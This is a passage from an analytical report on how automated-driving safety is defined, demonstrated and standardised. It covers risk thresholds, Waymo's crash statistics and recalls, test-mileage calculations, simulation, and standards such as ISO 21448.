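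They add that a safety definition has to cover how a car stays within its operational design domain, because there is no driver to decide against setting off in a snowstorm.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) broadly agree with the redefinition, but in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* they argue that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough, because the most general one is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". They think the new term "loss" is confusing because it mixes harm with its effects on society. They would rather keep the usual structure, in which risk combines probability and severity, and define harm as damage to something people value, such as health, mobility or respect for the law.

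This difference is mostly about vocabulary, but using constraints raises a practical problem because they can conflict. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry may have to either cross a solid line, breaking a traffic rule, or delay an ambulance. Under positive risk balance, engineers could choose whichever does less harm, whereas with constraints someone has to write down the exceptions or rank the rules beforehand. And if interest groups can keep adding constraints, a car that would save many lives may never satisfy all of them.

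Companies may use more than a single number to decide whether a system is ready. Koopman and Widen criticise Waymo for making positive risk balance the main theme of its public statements about safety. But *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes how a developer might make this decision by assessing the residual risk of each new deployment. The journal version lists 12 readiness criteria, covering areas such as system safety and cybersecurity. Such a list resembles Koopman and Widen's approach in form, but the important difference is who chooses the criteria and judges whether the car has met them.

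### What European rules mean by safe

These choices matter more once a definition is in a regulation. Nolte and colleagues reviewed how United Nations, European Union, German and British rules for automated vehicles use the terms "safety" and "risk". They distinguish absolute notions of safety, in which no risk is tolerable, from relative ones, in which a sufficiently low risk is tolerable. Engineers almost always mean the relative kind, but lawyers may not, and in everyday English being safe means not being at risk.

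A manufacturer cannot comply with a rule based on the absolute meaning, because any car that moves will sometimes endanger someone on the road. Making the car extremely cautious could bring it closer to the absolute standard, but a taxi that cautious would hardly get its passengers anywhere. Nolte and colleagues warn that such rules create legal uncertainty and could keep the technology off the road.

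The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for Level 4 vehicles both use the relative meaning. Both define "unreasonable" risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but neither defines risk or safety.

That wording does not settle the example of the 80 deaths. If "overall" means everyone's risk added together, the rise in pedestrian deaths does not matter. If it means that the risk to occupants and the risk to other road users must each be no higher, the fleet may fail. The baseline also differs from the one in positive risk balance. Suppose 25 of the original 100 deaths happened because drivers were drunk, speeding or using their phones. Careful drivers would then have caused 75 deaths, fewer than the fleet's 80.

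The United Nations rules also prohibit the system from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos (2023), in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, propose estimating residual risk from scenarios recorded in real traffic and relating the estimate to this requirement. A fleet can save lives overall and still violate the requirement if one of its cars runs over someone whom a careful driver would have avoided.

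The table shows how the example fleet fares under each criterion, including the four- or fivefold improvement that might be enough for people to tolerate the vehicles. Liu and colleagues, whom Koopman and Widen cite, found that broad acceptance might take a hundredfold improvement.

| Criterion | Does the fleet pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes | Twenty fewer people die |
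| Four or five times safer than human drivers | No | Deaths would have to fall to between 20 and 25 |
| No group of road users worse off | No | Pedestrian deaths rise by a third |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends | Affordable changes might prevent more deaths |
| Quantitative risk norm | Depends | The answer turns on the limits for total deaths and for collisions with pedestrians |
| Burton and McDermid's conditions | Undecided | The totals do not show how reliable they are or what risk is tolerable |
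| Koopman and Widen's constraints | No | Risk has moved onto pedestrians |
| United Nations and European Union definition | Depends | "Overall" is ambiguous, and the baseline is a careful driver |

### The cost of waiting

If the forecast is right, every "No" in the table means 20 more deaths for each year that human drivers stay in charge. If the country refuses the cars and waits five years for a version that reduces deaths to 10, 100 more people will die during the wait than if it had accepted the first version. Koopman and Widen trace the popular form of this argument to a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argued for deploying automated cars once they are even 10% safer than human drivers. Supporters often add that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good.

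A bolder version allows more deaths at first, because early deployment could save more lives later than are lost now if it brings forward the day when crashes almost disappear. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial because it moves risk from future road users to present ones, who have not agreed to it. The argument also depends on a benefit that may arrive late or never.

Their main objection to the moderate version is that nobody could know in time whether the cars were 10% safer. When they wrote, robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles, while Americans drove about 74 million miles per death. Fleets have driven much more since then, but the objection still applies to each new version of the software. If a country expects 80 deaths and gets 120, five years of early deployment will add 100 deaths instead of preventing 100.

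The calculation is also based on automated cars replacing every driver at once. If they do only 1% of the driving, a 20% improvement prevents one death every five years in this country. A short delay at that stage does much less harm than the argument implies. A mistake also does much less harm when there are few automated cars, which is a good reason to start with a small fleet and watch it closely.

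Most critics are not asking for near-perfect cars. In the example, they want the maker to prevent the extra pedestrian deaths. A six-month delay for a redesign would mean 10 more deaths at full deployment. If the redesign then brings pedestrian deaths back to 30 without making anything else worse, it saves 10 lives a year and makes up for the delay in one year. But if the maker can fix the problem just as quickly in cars already on the road, delaying deployment has no benefit.

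Koopman and Widen also expect people to react badly to a pattern of deaths that the maker could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total deaths have fallen. A loss of public trust could delay the technology for longer than the redesign would have. The argument against waiting is persuasive against anyone who demands perfection, but it is a much weaker reason to deploy before there is enough evidence that the cars are safer, because it assumes they already are.

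### Which proposals deal with interactions

A new threshold does not help engineers find hazards that come from interactions. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, the robotaxis that blocked the streets were working roughly as intended.

Positive risk balance changes only the threshold. If nobody died because of the blocked streets, the day would hardly affect a company's figures. If someone did, the company would add the death to its total only afterwards. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Koopman and Widen warn that they often treat failures as independent, although a power cut or a faulty software update can affect hundreds of cars at once. Requiring that the cars be five times safer, or that no group be worse off, does not solve this problem.

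The quantitative risk norm changes the threshold and reorganises the analysis. Warg and colleagues allow for incidents that a car induces among other road users, though they admit that these are harder to define. They assume that engineers can treat an incident with several parties as the sum of incidents between two parties. That may work for a three-car pile-up, but it does not work for a queue of robotaxis waiting for an answer from the same control room, because the danger comes from the number of cars, not from any pair of them.

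Burton and McDermid address interactions directly, by tracing systemic failures through the three layers described earlier and by asking for resilient cars. In San Francisco, a resilient car would have cleared the junction without waiting for help. They set no threshold, so a regulator would need to take one from another proposal.

Under Koopman and Widen's constraints, the blocked streets would have been a safety failure even if no one was hurt. The constraints give engineers a reason to look for such hazards but no method for finding them, because the paper deliberately leaves out hazard analysis. An engineer could combine a constraint against blocking emergency vehicles with STPA, a hazard analysis method.

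Someone also has to know which constraints to write, and human drivers have satisfied many of them without being told. *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads* (Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn, 2025) describes a project to model what keeps people safe on public roads as a whole. The project is run by MISRA, the consortium that brought controllability into the industry. It starts from roads before automation, whose safety rests on what the paper calls an "undocumented" argument. For example, a driver who sees an ambulance in the mirror will usually find a way to make room for it, even when the traffic lights have failed. An automated car removes that driver, and the writers of its safety case may not realise they are still assuming one.

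## Can a good driving record stand in for assurance?

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, and the results for Waymo are very good. But these results describe past driving, and whoever approves a car has to judge how it will drive in future, often with new software or in a new place. That is why approval still needs the hazard analyses and safety cases that engineers find so hard to complete, though developers who judge safety by crash statistics could fairly question the need for them.

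### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. It uses the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose automated cars kill people at exactly that rate. The chance that they drive n miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)^n, which is almost the same as e^(−0.0000000109n). The further they drive without a death, the harder it is to put the result down to luck. For 95% confidence that their true rate is no higher than the human one, n has to be so large that luck would produce a clean record only one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 1/20 and solving for n gives:

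n = ln(20) ÷ 0.0000000109 = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Once someone has died, the cars have to drive further. The calculation then uses Kalra and Paddock's formula for the chance of seeing that many deaths or fewer. The table applies this formula to the same death rate.

| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
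|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

A fleet that is five times safer than human drivers can still easily fail the first version of the test, since it has a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Its chance of passing rises to 87% by 578 million miles, because the test then allows two deaths.

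Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, the distance needed is roughly

n = λ₁ × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fleet that is 20% safer than people, this comes to more than 11 billion miles. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the distance.

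The human rate also changes. It was 1.73 in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, the 275 million miles would fall to 224 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety from a driving record before putting cars on the road. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver, but largely by running a taxi service, so this record was not available when it decided to start the service.

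### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. It includes every crash of each kind, whoever was at fault.

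| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |
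| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for rare events, calculated from Waymo's counts. They ignore uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

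Almost half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided were at junctions. It does least well in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of the injury crashes it still has. It had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 human drivers would have had, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo gets its own crash data from the reports that federal rules require of every company operating automated cars. These reports include very minor contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Police databases leave out many such collisions, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or deploy an airbag, which are easier to compare between the two sources.

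The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison, against 1.95 in Phoenix.

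They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In the national figures, a collision between two ordinary cars counts as one crash over the miles of both, but when a robotaxi hits an ordinary car, the crash is counted over the robotaxi's miles alone. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's death rate lacks this adjustment, so it is a stricter test for a small fleet than it appears.

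The researchers increased the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that police never hear about, which favours Waymo. Without this increase, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,023 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. They did not increase the figures for serious injuries and airbags in this way.

A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and often has no passengers, which must explain some of the reduction in injuries. It does not explain why airbag deployments fell by the same percentage, since Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

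The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo has not compared its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such people drive, but they would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo. Car age is a better-founded worry about the comparison, since new cars with automatic emergency braking are safer whoever drives them.

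*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports and are better evidence of who was to blame, but Waymo helped to carry out the study.

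Waymo's own researchers produced the main comparison. Journals reviewed the methods, and the company publishes its crash lists, mileage and figures for human drivers so that others can repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covered the driverless crashes of every company that filed reports between 2021 and 2024. It compared the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which does not require mileage data. Its results agree with the large reductions Waymo found at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show whether robotaxis crash less often overall.

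The result has also been fairly stable. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the figure at 271.3 million. If the first result had been luck, the reduction would probably have shrunk as the mileage grew.

### Deaths

The record is too short to settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At most three of the crashes in that category were fatal, unless some fatal crashes are missing because Waymo has not obtained the police reports.

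If nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement at the 2013 death rate but would be enough at the 2022 rate. If each of the three crashes had killed one person, the fleet would need 711 million miles at the 2013 rate. Neither national rate is an exact comparison, because both include freeways, country roads and lorries.

A single death can increase the number of miles a test requires, even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The published record ends in June and does not cover Dallas. If a test had recorded no deaths until then, counting this one would raise the required mileage from 275 million to 435 million.

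The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its system in place of the drivers involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the simulation cannot reveal deaths that only an automated car would cause, such as those from a rare software error at high speed.

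### New software and new cities

Waymo combines all its software versions in one record because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. A bad update could therefore go unnoticed in the overall figures for some time. Suppose a new version causes serious crashes at five times the previous rate and drives 20 million miles before Waymo replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is 0.2. For the new version it is about 1.1, and there is a one-in-three chance that no serious crash would occur.

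Injuries are more common, so they would reveal a problem sooner. The same distance normally produces about 13 injury crashes, so a version that doubled the number would probably stand out. A general decline in driving can show up quite quickly in data from a large fleet, but a fault that causes rare and severe crashes may go unnoticed.

New cities have the same problem. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too little there. The record now includes Atlanta, but most of the cities Waymo serves are outside the five areas covered. None of the five gets much snow, so the record is poor evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Denver winter.

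Waymo replies that it does not rely on the record to approve new versions. It tests each version against set criteria before release, and explains in its safety case why those criteria are good enough. Good results on the road are then evidence that this process works, and that it will probably work for the next version and the next city too. This is the best argument for applying a driving record to versions and cities it doesn't cover. Passengers similarly board a new type of aircraft because they trust the process that approved it. But the argument depends on the process being reliable, and in 2025 and 2026 Waymo approved corrections that did not work.

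### What the averages hid

American law requires a car's maker to correct a safety defect through a recall, which for robotaxis is usually a software update. The table lists recalls of Waymo's cars.

| Recall | Dangerous behaviour | Vehicles | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Incidents continued after the update |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway work zones | Over 3,800 | Cars entered closed lanes again in October and November |
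| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Waymo had already updated the software |

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reported that violations continued after the recall. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives more detail. Waymo said it had finished installing the correction by 17 November 2025. A year later, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that most of the reported incidents happened after the November 2025 date, and it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

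The freeway problem followed a similar course. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described cars driving past signs closing a slip road. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the June recall report listed more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo made changes and brought the rides back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned the cars from freeways.

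Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus recall or from the closed lanes, so these incidents did not add to its crash figures. The headline comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded the freeway incidents even if they had caused crashes. Potter notes that Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes. That figure may be correct, but it is not evidence about freeway driving.

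The danger could still be considerable. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one in a hundred hit a road worker, there would be about one serious crash a year, compared with three in the whole published record. Waymo could report a large overall reduction in crashes even though road workers faced a new risk.

Human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed lanes, and the recalls do not show whether Waymo's cars do so more often. Regulators also noticed these patterns before anyone was hurt, which is to the system's credit. A company can correct thousands of robotaxis at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. The more serious problem for assurance is that Waymo believed it had corrected two dangerous behaviours when it had not. Waymo could not have learned this from its low crash rate, because the incidents had not caused crashes.

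### Indicators that come before a crash

Engineers call counts of collisions and injuries lagging indicators because they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure how often something happens that could lead to harm, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian or a car entering a closed lane. These events are usually much more common than crashes, so engineers can learn from them sooner.

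A number alone is not enough to assure safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and engineers have to revise the argument.

For example, a company might claim in its safety case that its cars recognise and avoid closed freeway lanes. The indicator could be the number of closed lanes entered per million freeway miles, with a threshold of one. If the cars enter three in a million miles, the claim has failed even if every lane was empty. The company can then suspend freeway driving without waiting for an injury. If the claim is that a new version has corrected the behaviour, even one repeat might be enough to reject it.

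Choosing a threshold for the indicator is difficult. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be acceptable if radar and other cameras detect the ones it misses, but not if all the sensors tend to miss the same people. The indicator also has to be connected to harm. Smooth cornering makes passengers comfortable, but a car can corner smoothly and still run a red light.

Leading indicators are most useful for behaviour engineers have already thought about. A company that had never considered school buses would probably not count how often its cars passed them. General indicators, such as sudden braking or complaints from the public, may reveal something unexpected, but someone then has to investigate the cause.

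### Can simulation fill the gap?

Simulation lets engineers test a new version of the driving system before it goes on the road. They can also change one detail at a time, such as how far away a child is when running into the street, an experiment that would be unethical with a real child. If engineers find a fault while the vehicle is driving in traffic, they can recreate the scene in simulation and check whether a correction works in that scene.

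But a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, as one of Stilgoe's interviewees objected. Part of the problem is that the scenarios are scripted. If nobody writes a test in which police slow traffic by weaving across the lanes, the car can pass every test and still try to overtake the police.

*TeraSim* (2025) tries to solve this by letting simulated road users move and react freely. Its developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs. The system had 0.00416 crashes per mile, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. The runs also produced unscripted dangerous events.

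This partly answers the objection, because known kinds of road user can combine in ways the designers did not expect. But the developers gave the software perfect information about the objects around it and the traffic lights, so the test could not show what happens when a camera misses a cyclist or mistakes a reflection for a car. It also could not include kinds of event missing from the traffic model. A simulation in which the mobile network never fails would not have produced the queue for remote help that formed during the San Francisco power cut.

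Another difficulty is that learned software may rely on features that engineers don't think to test. Koopman, Kane and Black pointed out in 2019 that engineers choose test conditions that matter to people, such as a pedestrian's size, clothing and surroundings. In their example, a chance pattern in the training data leads the software to use shirt colour to predict whether someone will step into the road. A tester who doesn't know this may never vary shirt colour, even in a million simulated crossings.

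A car can also pass a simulated test by luck, for example by choosing a path that happens to miss a pedestrian it never detected. Changing the scene slightly can expose some lucky passes, but engineers also need to examine what the car detected and how it made its decision. The million crossings are better evidence if the car detected the pedestrian in each one.

Engineers can use road data to test a simulation. They can use the simulation to predict how often cars will brake hard in a new city, then compare the prediction with the first few weeks of driving there. Good predictions would give them reason to trust the simulation for similar events. They would be weaker evidence about events too rare to occur in those weeks, which are the events engineers most need simulation to study.

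### Which concerns has the record answered?

Waymo's record in its five areas shows that learned software can have fewer ordinary crashes on city streets than the average human driver. Some engineers had doubted that such software could drive safely when nobody could fully specify or explain its behaviour. The reductions in crashes are too large for luck, under-reporting or empty cars to explain, and pedestrians and cyclists benefit as well as passengers. An engineer would now need strong evidence to claim that Waymo's everyday city driving is more dangerous than the human average.

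The record is good but indirect evidence that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. If their true death rate is a fifth of the human rate, a few hundred million more miles may be enough to confirm it.

Concerns about changes after approval, rare situations and interactions remain. Crash rates did not show that two corrections had failed, and they barely reflect a day when hundreds of stationary taxis block a city. Other companies also cannot use Waymo's result as evidence for their own cars, which have different sensors, software and operating procedures. A new company has no record when it asks to carry its first passenger without a driver, so it has to rely on its engineering, its tests and the safety case that connects them.

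## How far do new technical standards answer the engineers?

In March 2017, when the functional safety experts held their workshop, ISO 26262 was the only available standard in the table below. Each of their main concerns now has at least one standard dealing with it. The newer standards mostly set out which questions a company should answer and what it should record. The company, or whoever checks its work, must decide how much evidence is enough and how much risk may remain.

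| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics | Second edition (2018) in force, third in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but not well enough | First edition (2022) in force, second in early draft |
| ISO 34502 | Choosing scenarios for testing automated driving | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Third edition published in 2023 |
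| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Published in 2024, revision begun |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | Published in 2025 |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish a "PAS" or a "TS" with less agreement among its members than a full international standard needs. All six documents are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

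### The missing driver

ISO 26262 changes slowly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which covers software, passed a review in 2024 and remains current. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported that preparations for a third edition began in autumn 2023 and forecast publication in 2027 at the earliest. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a 12-week vote on drafts that include ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware.

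The hardware draft still covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. It excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Problems such as a car waiting indefinitely behind a parked van will therefore continue to fall under other standards.

Part 3 covers controllability. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024), a project notice from the German standards body, gives that part a new title, but the title does not show whether the controllability rating will change as Shinde and colleagues proposed.

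ISO 21448 avoids much of the difficulty because it does not use ASIL grades. Instead, engineers must deal with any hazard that is neither harmless nor generally controllable by people. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, thought this could be seen as a step backwards, because it ignores how often a car meets the dangerous situation and treats slightly and severely dangerous hazards alike. This loss of detail matters less for a driverless car, because controllability already did little to distinguish between its hazards. Putze and colleagues also wanted the definition of controllability to include the system's own reactions, much as the workshop's participants did.

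The standard also covers mistakes by drivers. Its introduction gives the examples of a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 and one who thinks a function is on when it is off. Engineers have to consider both, but they still have to find out how often drivers make these mistakes.

### A camera and the low sun

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, explains that ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 drops that assumption, so engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness. Patel and colleagues describe how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, known and unknown.

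Suppose a driverless taxi is heading west on a winter evening, with the sun shining straight into its main camera. The camera cannot make out a pedestrian on a crossing, even though nothing is broken. The steps below follow the standard as summarised in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The taxi and all the numbers are invented.

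1. **Describe the system.** The engineers record what the taxi should do, which sensors it has and where it will drive.
2. **Find the hazard and set a limit.** The taxi might drive on without seeing what is ahead, which is neither harmless nor generally controllable. The engineers decide that such "blind spells" may cause at most one serious injury in 100 million miles. This is the acceptance criterion.
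3. **Look for triggering conditions.** They find that the camera fails when the sun is close to its line of sight, and that a wet road makes this worse.
4. **Change the design.** They might add a laser sensor, make the taxi slow down in glare, or keep it off certain streets before sunset. Then they go back to the first step, because a taxi that slows suddenly in glare could cause a crash behind it.
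5. **Plan the tests.** They turn the limit into a validation target, such as a number of miles to drive without a blind spell.
6. **Test the known scenarios.** On a track and in simulation, they put a dummy on a crossing and vary the height of the sun, the road surface and the dummy's clothes.
7. **Search for unknown ones.** They drive long distances on routes like those the taxi will use.
8. **Argue for release.** They review the results and set out why the remaining risk is acceptable.
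9. **Keep watching.** Once the taxi is in service, they check whether blind spells are as rare as they estimated.

Most of the mathematics is in the fifth step. Suppose someone is in the taxi's path in one blind spell out of 100, fails to get clear in half of those cases, and suffers a serious injury in a fifth of the resulting collisions. The chance that a blind spell ends in a serious injury is then:

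1/100 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/1,000

The taxi can therefore have a thousand times as many blind spells as injuries, or one every 100,000 miles. Using Kalra and Paddock's formula, the engineers need ln(20) × 100,000, or about 300,000, miles without a blind spell to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than this. If they counted injuries instead, they would need about 300 million miles without one.

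An annex to the standard allows a further shortcut. The rate of blind spells from low sun equals the number of times the taxi faces low sun per mile, multiplied by the chance that the camera fails each time. If the taxi faces low sun once every 100 miles, the camera is allowed to fail in one such encounter out of 1,000. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than that, and the engineers can collect them quickly by driving west on clear evenings.

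The engineers also have to measure how often the taxi faces low sun, and the two uncertainties add up. If each figure has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%. To reach 95% overall, they can aim for 97.5% on each, which raises the number of encounters needed to about 3,700.

A single failure ends the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the engineers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad system more chances to pass by luck. Under this rule, even a taxi ten times better than the limit would fail about three times out of ten.

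### How rare is rare enough?

The low-sun taxi calculation is less reliable than it looks, because it has the same three faults that Putze and colleagues found in the standard's own worked example.

The engineers may have taken their figure of one serious injury in five collisions from ordinary crashes, in which drivers usually brake, whereas a taxi that cannot detect what is ahead will not. If four collisions in five cause serious injury, such detection failures must occur no more than once every 400,000 miles, and the engineers have tested too little.

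Pedestrians can also suffer the same injury in other ways, such as when the taxi swerves. The standard's example allots all of the permitted harm to one kind of dangerous behaviour, so a taxi with five kinds could cause five times as much. Finally, the probabilities depend on the taxi itself. If an update to its route planner sends it past more schools, someone will be in its path more often.

The limit of one injury in 100 million miles is even harder to justify, given the lack of guidance on unknown triggering conditions that Burton and McDermid criticised. The standard names several general principles for setting limits, including positive risk balance, reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, doing at least as well as an existing system, and comparing the risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. It does not say which to choose, and they can produce very different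 limits. In practice, according to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), engineers have relied heavily on databases of fatal crashes and studies of everyday driving.

Low sun is an easy case because everyone knows about it. Suppose a new glass tower reflects the morning sun into a junction from the west. Engineers can learn nothing about that glare from the 3,700 evening encounters. The 300,000-mile drive puts an upper limit on how often the car is blinded from any cause, but only for the streets, seasons and software in the test. If the tower opens the following spring, the engineers have no figure for its glare. Burton and McDermid expect combinations of events in the car and its surroundings to be the hardest conditions to predict.

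Experts disagree on whether the standard requires numbers. Burton (2022) wrote in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that it does. Putze and colleagues, who read the relevant clauses in more detail, found that a company may assess all its risks in words. A company could apparently comply by arguing that blind spells are "very unlikely" without giving a rate. Putze and colleagues also found few sentences containing "shall", the word that marks a requirement, and no definition of "hazardous behaviour", although several other definitions depend on it.

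The committee has good reason to be reluctant, because how many injuries a city should tolerate is a political question, and engineers from car companies have no mandate to answer it. A standard could still require each company to state its limit and show where it came from. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that experts at a seminar in April 2024 still found no guidance in ISO 21448 on how much residual risk is acceptable.

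### Too many situations to test

The test engineers whom Knauss and colleagues interviewed took most of their scenarios from accident records. ISO 34502 gives them a more systematic way to build scenarios. They consider what could disturb the car's perception (such as low sun), the traffic around it (such as a car cutting in) or its control over its own movement (such as a gust of wind).

Japanese car makers use a similar approach. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* from JAMA, their trade association, derives perception scenarios from the way each sensor works. For radar, these include signals that bounce off the road surface. Engineers can therefore use physics to identify a test before a related accident has happened. But they still have to choose the range of each condition and which conditions to combine, so the problem of millions of combinations remains.

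ISO/TS 5083 brings design, verification and validation for automated driving into one document. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft, which suggested that "a similar amount of real-world test driving" "seems appropriate" for Level 3 systems as for the best Level 2 systems. They point out that calculating the test distance for higher levels the same way as for Level 2 would give a target nobody could meet.

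The suggestion is practical, but it weakens the link between testing and risk. A Level 2 car has a driver who should catch its mistakes, so the same number of miles is weaker evidence of how safe a car is when nobody is watching it. Betschinske and colleagues, whose research the supplier Continental funded, also assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including simulation and choosing more demanding routes. All had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that these ratings were their own judgement.

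### Software that learns

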